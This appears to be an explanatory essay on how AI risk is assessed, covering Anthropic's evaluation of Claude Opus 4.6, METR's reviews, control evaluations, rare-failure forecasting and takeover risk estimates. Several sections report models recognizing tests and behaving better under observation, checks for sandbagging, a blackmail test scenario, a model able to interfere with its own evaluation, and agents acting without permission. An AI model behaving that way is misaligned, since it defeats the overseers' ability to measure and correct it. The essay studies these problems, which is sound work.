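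About a year later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had scored so high on most of its automated tests that they could no longer rule anything out. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average expert score | 48.3% |
| Making a small language model train faster | 4 times as fast | 34 times |
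| Making low-level computing code run faster | 100 times as fast | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental scaffold |
| Small research projects in AI | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Hard software repairs | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |

Shlegeris was right about the benchmarks, but Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the dangerous levels, though it had to rely more on human trials and its own judgment.

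When developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to do dangerous things, they have to make a harder case, which Chan describes as saying that it can't do them while people are watching it closely. Shlegeris's organization develops control evaluations for this purpose. Evaluators assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards, and people playing its part look for a strategy that would work. Shlegeris compares this to a bank, which can't be sure that every teller is honest and so makes theft difficult for all of them. These tests measure a model together with its safeguards, so the result can change whenever the developer alters either one.

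### Why METR could not put a ceiling on Mythos

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had jumped ahead of the trend. The website Tokenfeed reports that METR estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR needs tasks that are too long for the model, as well as tasks it can do, to accurately fit its curve of success against task length. A January update increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But only five of the 228 tasks were in the longest range.

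METR calculates the interval by drawing a random sample of the tasks many times and refitting the curve each time. If a sample omits the few tasks that Mythos failed, the curve barely falls for long tasks, and the estimated horizon becomes very long. The figure of 55 hours therefore partly reflects a shortage of hard tasks. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

An interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers about 2.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is nearly 11 months of progress, or five releases at a rate of six a year. Even though METR had tested the model itself, the uncertainty about its ability was as large as the error in a fairly poor forecast.

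METR (2026) had already given a wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around a horizon of nearly five hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of the task collection. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, some recent figures fell by up to 20%.

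METR couldn't measure the upper end of the Mythos interval, which a safety argument depends on. The lower end is still useful for judging whether the model can do a day's work.

### How Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 after it passed the tests

One of Anthropic's danger levels for autonomy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Since automated tests could no longer rule this out for Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model had more than a 50% chance of being able to replace such a researcher, given up to three months of improvements to its tools.

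Of the 16 people, eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

The most serious weakness is that the survey question doesn't distinguish unlikely from very unlikely. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace a researcher, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely", and the final result would have been the same. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes this criticism and recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that even a 10% chance should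 be enough to treat the model as having crossed the level, because the developer's job is to rule the danger out.

METR also found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 of 15 with one answer missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether the model had reached the level, and its key table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought that both this wording and contacting only the people who had given alarming answers could have encouraged reassuring ones.

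METR also doubted that staff could judge this accurately, given its earlier experiments on how AI affects programmers. The survey gives some support to that doubt, because staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that range must reflect real differences between jobs, but probably not all of it.

Full automation may also be the wrong thing to look for. METR points out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

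Anthropic also had other evidence, including records of many real tasks that staff gave Opus 4.6 and it failed, though a junior researcher would have found them straightforward. It had deliberately surveyed people besides its heaviest AI users, because those users' work might be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic conceded that its case was weaker than for any previous model. As a precaution, it prepared the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the level. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that fixed levels of ability were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the science of testing couldn't settle whether a model had passed one.

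Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the reliance on the survey "crazy". He thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. thezvi, who quotes Barnett, thought the release was the right decision but objected to how Anthropic had reached it.

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it did not remove anything.

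### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester didn't find the right way to use it. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level computing code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times as fast and about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. With the same weights, the model's best result was 190 times as fast using the standard scaffold and 427 times as fast using an experimental one.

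Anthropic tries to reduce this gap by testing several versions of a model from its training process and counting the highest score. It also lets models use tools and reason at length, and it rewrites prompts after studying failures. But some of its human trials take so long that it has to run them on a version earlier than the one it releases. Ordinary errors can also affect test results. Anthropic found faults in its grading software, and Opus 4.6 sometimes kept working on a correct solution until it introduced a bug.

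Outside testers usually have less time. According to thezvi, Britain's AI Security Institute had an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. After release, millions of people can try new prompts and tools for months, so they may well find a method that the testers missed.

### Models that recognize a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and how much this matters depends on what the test measures. A model can spoil a test of behaviour, such as whether it will deceive its user, just by behaving well during the test. To spoil a test of ability, it would have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

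Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 behaves more safely, or scores below its ability, when it detects signs of a test. Its researchers identified patterns in the network's internal activity that appeared at those times and suppressed them. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made it look slightly safer than it was. Its scores on two tests of biological knowledge did not change significantly, so the researchers found no sign that it had been scoring below its ability.

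Suppression can mostly remove the visible evidence that a model knows it is in a test, while the model still knows. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, and under suppression it almost never mentioned that the situation might be artificial. But when the researchers used another tool to interpret its internal activity, they still found frequent signs that it knew.

Anthropic also had another of its models read 1,000 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and people checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases, but Anthropic acknowledged this check could easily miss a subtle case that the model never put into words. In 2025, METR similarly used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions increased METR's confidence in the results. Both checks work best if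 a model that hides its ability also writes about doing so.

A better safeguard may be to compare scores that should rise together. As thezvi points out, Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on harmless biology tasks but no better on several dangerous ones. It did slightly worse in the virus-planning trial, though that may simply be because the experts had three days with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5. Still, evaluators can investigate a mismatch like this regardless of what the model writes about its intentions.

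People disagree about how worrying it is that models can recognize tests. Apollo Research didn't reach a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested and Apollo had too little time to work around this. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said it was becoming harder to distinguish a well-behaved model from one responding to the test. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind replied that tests tend to share recognizable language, which any capable model would notice. Krier is probably right about the cause, and more realistic tests should help. But if a developer knows that a model recognized a test, it still can't assume that the model's good behaviour will continue outside the test.

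Testers also increasingly depend on the models they are testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software used to evaluate that same model. The company didn't consider this a significant risk because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But it noted that a model with such goals could interfere with its own assessment.

### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

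Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every million requests. A test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of showing this even once, but a service with a billion requests would produce about 1,000 cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test in which none occurred.

For each prompt, the researchers estimate the chance that the model's answer will be harmful, rather than just recording whether a given answer was. They call this the elicitation probability, p. A prompt that the model seems to refuse every time may have a p of one in 10,000. The researchers can estimate p by collecting many answers to the same prompt. If they are interested in one exact answer, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

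Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. Q(100) marks the worst 1% of prompts, for example, and Q(1,000) marks the worst 0.1%. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. It suggests that, for sufficiently large n, the quantity −ln(−ln Q(n)) should often rise in a straight line as ln n increases. The same relation can be written as

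−ln Q(n) = K/n^d

The researchers find the constants K and d by fitting the line to the ten worst prompts in the test, then extend the line to a much larger n.

In a test with 1,000 prompts, Q(100) might be 0.0001 and Q(1,000) might be 0.001. The left side of the equation would then fall from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 3.89, so Q(100,000) would be about 0.02. The tester would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a harmful answer about one time in 50, although the worst prompt in the test did so only one time in 1,000.

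Small risks also add up across prompts, just as they do across a series of model releases. If each of a million prompts had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, so the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake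 because they make a model look safe.

In a more realistic version, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, varying the instructions that set the model's role. When no instructions in the small test made the harmful choice the more likely one, the method's predictions of that choice's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average.

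These results make the method useful for a developer deciding whether to release a finished model. But it assumes that prompts after release will be of the same kind as those in the test. Real attackers learn from their failures and change their approach, which the researchers didn't test. Their largest extrapolations were about a thousandfold, far less than the step from a test to billions of requests. The method is even weaker at forecasting loss of control. If a model misbehaved only when it was sure that nobody was testing it, every p in the test could be practically zero, and extrapolating from the ten worst results wouldn't reveal the danger.

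### Harder tests and what they cost

One way to regain an upper bound is to write tests that even the best models fail. These limit evaluations look for the limit of a model's ability instead of checking whether it passes a threshold set for an earlier model. The compiler task still gave an upper bound for Opus 4.6, which fell well short on the hardest version, a task Anthropic rated at about 40 hours of expert work. But *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that by April, Mythos had completed two of three research tasks that Anthropic rated at more than 40 expert hours.

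Long tasks are expensive mainly because people have to do them first. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to measure how long each task takes. If it added 50 tasks of 32 hours each and had two people complete every one, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $300 an hour, that would cost $960,000, not counting failed attempts or task design.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If the best horizon doubles every four months and METR needs eight months to build new tasks, a horizon of 16 hours at the start would reach 64 hours by the time the tasks were ready. METR would have spent almost a million dollars on tasks already too short to provide an upper bound.

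Evaluators could avoid having to time people by using problems that nobody has solved. A model's failure on such a problem is informative, but once someone publishes the solution, later models may learn it in training. Trials with human participants measure the danger more directly, but they are slow and usually small. Anthropic's trial of creative biology involved 20 biologists with PhDs, each working for up to 20 hours. Those with access to a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, yet the graders didn't broadly agree that any single plan was likely to succeed. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was below the dangerous level, but someone else could reasonably regard a doubled score as substantial help.

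Even very long software tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR has found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A model that passes a test may therefore be less capable in practice than its score suggests. For the same reason, a model's failure is more reassuring, as long as the testers brought out its full ability.

### What a tester still has to predict

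A test measures a model with the tools available that day, but people will later use the model with newer ones. Anthropic therefore included a forecast in its survey about Opus 4.6 by asking about three months of improvements. Such forecasts are difficult. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result with the standard one, and Anthropic would have had to guess that this was possible if it had tested only the standard scaffold.

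The developer also has to allow for progress before the next test. If it tests every six months and the time horizon doubles every four, the horizon will be 2.8 times as long by the next test. A model with a 16-hour horizon today might by then have a successor with a 45-hour horizon, already in use inside the company. Testing more often reduces this problem, but the slower, more informative tests can't be run that often.

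Test results can arrive well after people start using a model. METR tested Mythos in March, when Anthropic's staff were already using it. METR added the result to its public page on 8 May, a month after selected organizations had received the model. At that point, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

These forecasts are much easier than naming a dangerous model years ahead, because they cover a few months and usually one developer, which has the best information about its own next model. Anthropic still had to make one in its assessment of Opus 4.6. It expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold for automating research, but it didn't say which one would.

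## Can risk be assessed by company or by year instead of by model?

Anthropic expected that some model in the near future could cross its threshold for automating research, which was a forecast about a company and a period. Many assessments of AI risk now deliberately take this form. Assessors estimate how likely a catastrophe is from everything a company is running, or from all AI within a year or a decade, without naming the model responsible.

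Assessing risk by company or by year avoids some of the difficulties of naming a model. Someone assessing a whole company doesn't need to decide whether three models called Gemini 4 are one generation, and can include prototypes that the company never intends to release, as well as harm that no single model causes. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes a gradual takeover in which people entrust more and more of the economy to a network of AI systems, until they can't run anything without the network, which can by then operate without them.

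A risk assessment of a company is less helpful to someone deciding about a particular release. It also misses copies of a model outside the company's control, since thieves or ordinary users who have the weights can run them anywhere.

### Reviewing everything a company runs

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer's overall risk of losing control of its AI, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. If four companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. But the companies train similar models in similar ways, so an assessor who misjudged one would probably misjudge the others too.

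METR first tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used AI and how quickly it was improving. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm AI agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed).

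METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have continued against a serious effort to stop them. It expected the danger to grow substantially in the following months. The conclusion applies to the four companies together, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, regardless of what the companies were releasing then. A fixed schedule prevents a company from avoiding review by keeping its best model private. But if time horizons double every four months, they quadruple in the eight months from March to November, so the first assessment would be out of date well before the second was due.

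The companies could not veto the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could remove non-public information about themselves. Any of them could also have left partway through without METR telling the public. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it objected to removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to the conclusion. A reader commented under the published summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. That fairly describes any voluntary review, so the report's reassuring parts probably deserve more scepticism than its alarming ones.

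### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks more closely at one company and examines how much AI is speeding up that company's own research. The speedup affects the risk from every model the company will build, because faster research leaves less time to notice and fix problems.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not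 have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

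Much of the acceleration is invisible from outside the companies. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models show that the underlying pace has increased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump. This is a strong reason to assess companies, since a forecaster who follows public releases would miss a change that affects all future models.

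METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

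In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. Suppose half of the company's progress used to come from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

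Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery two to three times as fast requires labour to be four to nine times as productive. Researchers also use up easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra estimates that labour would need to be about ten times as productive, though this figure is very uncertain.

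Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but this is weak confirmation because their earlier estimates of how much Opus 4.6 helped them ranged from 30% to 700%. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, but that extrapolation starts from an uncertain doubling on tasks with clear answers. Still, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

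Faster research doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are already dangerous. METR examined the company's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the redactions removed

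Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing the information might speed up what METR was measuring, but the arrangement lets Anthropic decide how much of the case the public can check.

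The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. Readers can compare the figure of 1.9 with the alternatives, but they can't do the same for the 80% that METR attributes to AI because, as Cotra notes, the redacted parts include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. The finding that there are no bottlenecks is just as hard to check. These two findings matter most for estimating the risk in 2027, because whether the pace keeps rising depends on AI's contribution and on bottlenecks.

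METR could say when redactions had affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. It accepted no payment from Anthropic except free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's comment that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

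A company's public wording can conceal how large its private estimate is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public statement in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. The confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with all this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

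### Figures that a company publishes about itself

Instead of relying on occasional inspections, companies could regularly publish the same few figures. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own first figures and said it expected them to change if developers agreed to slow down.

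Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that each figure addresses a different worry. If AI does most of the research, people may no longer understand how dangerous the resulting models are. AI agents now pass work to other agents, so people could gradually stop making the important decisions without choosing to. How a company uses its computing power shows what it is really working on, and outsiders can verify computing power more easily than most other inputs to research.

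None of the three figures measures risk. A company could double the share of its computing power that goes to safety research without becoming twice as safe, since, as the economist Li Gan observed, nobody has measured how much a given amount of that research reduces the danger. The figures would be most useful tracked over time. If a company overstates AI's share of its research in the same way every quarter, outsiders can still see whether the share is rising.

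Someone also has to check that the method behind a series hasn't changed. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor these figures, verify safety practices and report incidents.

The arrangement remains voluntary, which limits what METR can check. For its autumn visit, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the visit, before METR had reached any conclusion. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public still gets most of its information about AI and its risks from the companies.

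### Baum's checklist for the models of 2024

Assessors can look more broadly still, at a whole class of AI. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did this in 2024, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made people worry, possibly for the first time, that existing AI systems might take over. Baum listed characteristics that earlier writers had thought an AI might need to take over the world, and compared them with what language models could do.

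The list has seven entries. Six are abilities: increasing one's own intelligence, planning against opponents, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. The seventh is having goals that would lead to catastrophe. Baum combined them in a simple formula:

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. The first factor is the probability that AI with the six abilities takes over, and the second is the probability that its goals make it do so with catastrophic results. Baum did not put numbers into the formula, because there was too little theory about takeover and too little public information about the models. He also warned that the seven characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

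Baum concluded that the language models of 2024 fell well short of what a takeover would need. Later models might also fall short if their underlying method had fundamental limits, but experts disagreed about whether it did, and the models had already surprised people. He therefore recommended watching for changes in the seven characteristics, and thought more aggressive measures might be unwarranted until warning signs appeared.

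The conclusion was reasonable for its time, but the checklist has held up better. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview showed progress on hacking by completing a simulated attack on a computer network from start to finish. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has also made progress on the first ability, although people still direct the research. The seventh characteristic is harder to track because benchmark scores don't reveal a model's goals.

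### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument with numbers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
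| Building AI that plans, and that beats people at important tasks, becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to make such AI safe than to make it attractive but prone to seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some of it seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
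| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Critics can use the chain to find where they disagree. For example, someone who disputes only the third step can replace its 40% with 10% and get 1.3%. But the reviewers who worked through Carlsmith's steps still disagreed widely, giving totals from less than one in a million to more than three in four.

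Some of that range comes from multiplying uncertain probabilities. Suppose a chain has six steps, and for each one a forecaster thinks that 10%, 50% and 90% are equally likely to be the right probability. The average for each step is 50%, so if the errors are independent, the mean of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median is only 0.2%, because most combinations include enough low values to make the product tiny. The mean is almost eight times as high because of the rare combinations in which nearly every step is likely. The 9% of combinations with a product above 5% contribute about two-thirds of the mean.

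The mean and the median describe the same beliefs. The mean is the right one for a decision because a forecaster's overall probability of an event is the average of the probabilities that might be right, weighted by how likely each is. The median describes a typical combination, so reporting it as "the risk" leaves out the cases that contain most of the danger.

The errors may also not be independent, which matters even more. If the forecaster is wrong about how hard it is to make AI safe, the same mistake probably affects several steps. In the extreme case, all six steps are at 10%, all are at 50% or all are at 90%. The median combined probability is then 1.6% and the mean is 18%. So a forecaster with the same opinion about each step can get an answer anywhere from 0.2% to 18%, depending on how they combine the steps.

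Eliezer Yudkowsky also warns of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which an analyst can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. People tend to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened, in a world that would then look very different from today's. The steps also describe only one route to catastrophe, and there may be others. An analyst could equally push the estimate up by listing many routes, so there is reason to distrust the structure of any such estimate, whether the result is high or low.

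### Counting similar cases

A forecaster can avoid chains by finding a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and counting how often the event happened in it. Insurers do this with house fires. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall showed in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019) that the method works for human extinction from natural causes.

The evidence is that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000, which is less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At a yearly rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably below that too. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the risk over ten years is about 0.01%.

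The estimate shows that the AI risks in most published forecasts are far larger than natural risks, but it can't cover AI, which has existed for almost none of the 200,000 years. A forecaster has to choose another reference class for AI, and that choice largely determines the answer. A forecaster who groups AI with other new technologies that people feared will get a number close to zero, because none of them has wiped out humanity so far. The number will be high if the comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species, since humans have driven many other species to extinction. Neither comparison is absurd, and no count of past cases could decide between them.

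### Asking the experts

The most common way to get a number is to ask experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of about 14% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. As with the chains, a minority of large values raises the mean, although here the values come from different people.

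The answers were not very stable. Another group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome happening because people were unable to control AI, which should be less likely than the outcome happening for any reason.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). These judgements are consistent. For example, if the yearly risk doubles every year for ten years and the total risk is 10%, the risk is about 0.01% in the first year and about 5% in the tenth. Hubinger can therefore consider the decade extremely dangerous without suspecting any existing model or knowing which future model to suspect.

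One can compare estimates that cover different periods by assuming that the hazard is constant. The table also includes results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Estimate | Published figure | Equivalent for one decade |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% |
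| Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Median AI researcher, survey of 2,778 | 5% within 100 years | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith's original chain | 5% by 2070 | 1% |
| Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade | More than 10% |

The comparison is rough because some figures include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, few of these people would spread the risk evenly, and the older estimates predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. But the estimates range from 0.05% to more than 10%, a factor of over 200, which these differences can't easily explain. The tournament's two groups had the same definitions and deadline, and their medians still differed by a factor of eight. The groups spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasiveness, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

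### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a probability can come from past cases, a well-tested theory, or someone's judgement. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact because they have a record of impacts and a theory of how asteroids move. AI has no suitable set of comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgement.

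A good record can be a reason to trust someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build such a record for very rare events. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about unlikely disasters. One gives each disaster a 1% chance and the other gives 0.1%, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. That makes the result only about 2.5 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. Success with ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, may not carry over to questions about rare disasters.

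Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and expressing an expert's intuition as a percentage doesn't make it such a reason. They also worry that even a tiny probability, multiplied by the loss of all humanity, could seem to justify any policy. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

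Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects such numbers for another reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that it is a mistake to imagine AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right, so a single figure for the decade mixes a forecast about technology with a forecast about politics. Conditional forecasts, which give separate figures for different policies, would solve much of this problem. Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but that is itself an estimate of probability, and it is hard to challenge because it has no number.

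Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates are too imprecise for fine distinctions. A rule that allowed a risk of 1% and prohibited 2% would be meaningless when two well-informed groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight. But their alternative doesn't remove the need to estimate. Reporting incidents and protecting model weights from thieves are worthwhile at almost any level of risk. Delaying a useful model for a year is worthwhile only if the risk is large enough, so whoever delays or allows its release is judging roughly how large the risk is.

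Unreliable estimates aren't a reason to assume that a risk is low, either. Baum argues that even if all the experts think a catastrophic risk is minimal, it can be worth analysing because they may be mistaken. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure. The same reasoning could inflate any imaginary danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, so it carries weight only when there is independent reason to take the 1% chance of error seriously. For AI, the evidence of accelerating research and stronger hacking now provides that reason.

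Estimates are more trustworthy when the same people compare two situations. The biosecurity experts put the risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a team of virologists. Both figures could be far off, but any excess caution or alarm probably affected them in much the same way. The fivefold increase is therefore better evidence than either percentage, and governments should watch for AI that reaches that level.

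METR's reviews of Anthropic show that verbal assessments don't avoid the problem. In May 2026 METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was "very low". In November it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models had been "low". A reader can't tell whether METR thought the risk had doubled, risen a hundredfold or stayed much the same. Even a range as wide as a factor of ten would have given critics a specific claim to dispute and made it easier to see whether METR's estimate had changed by the next review.

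## How do capability thresholds trigger safeguards without a forecast?

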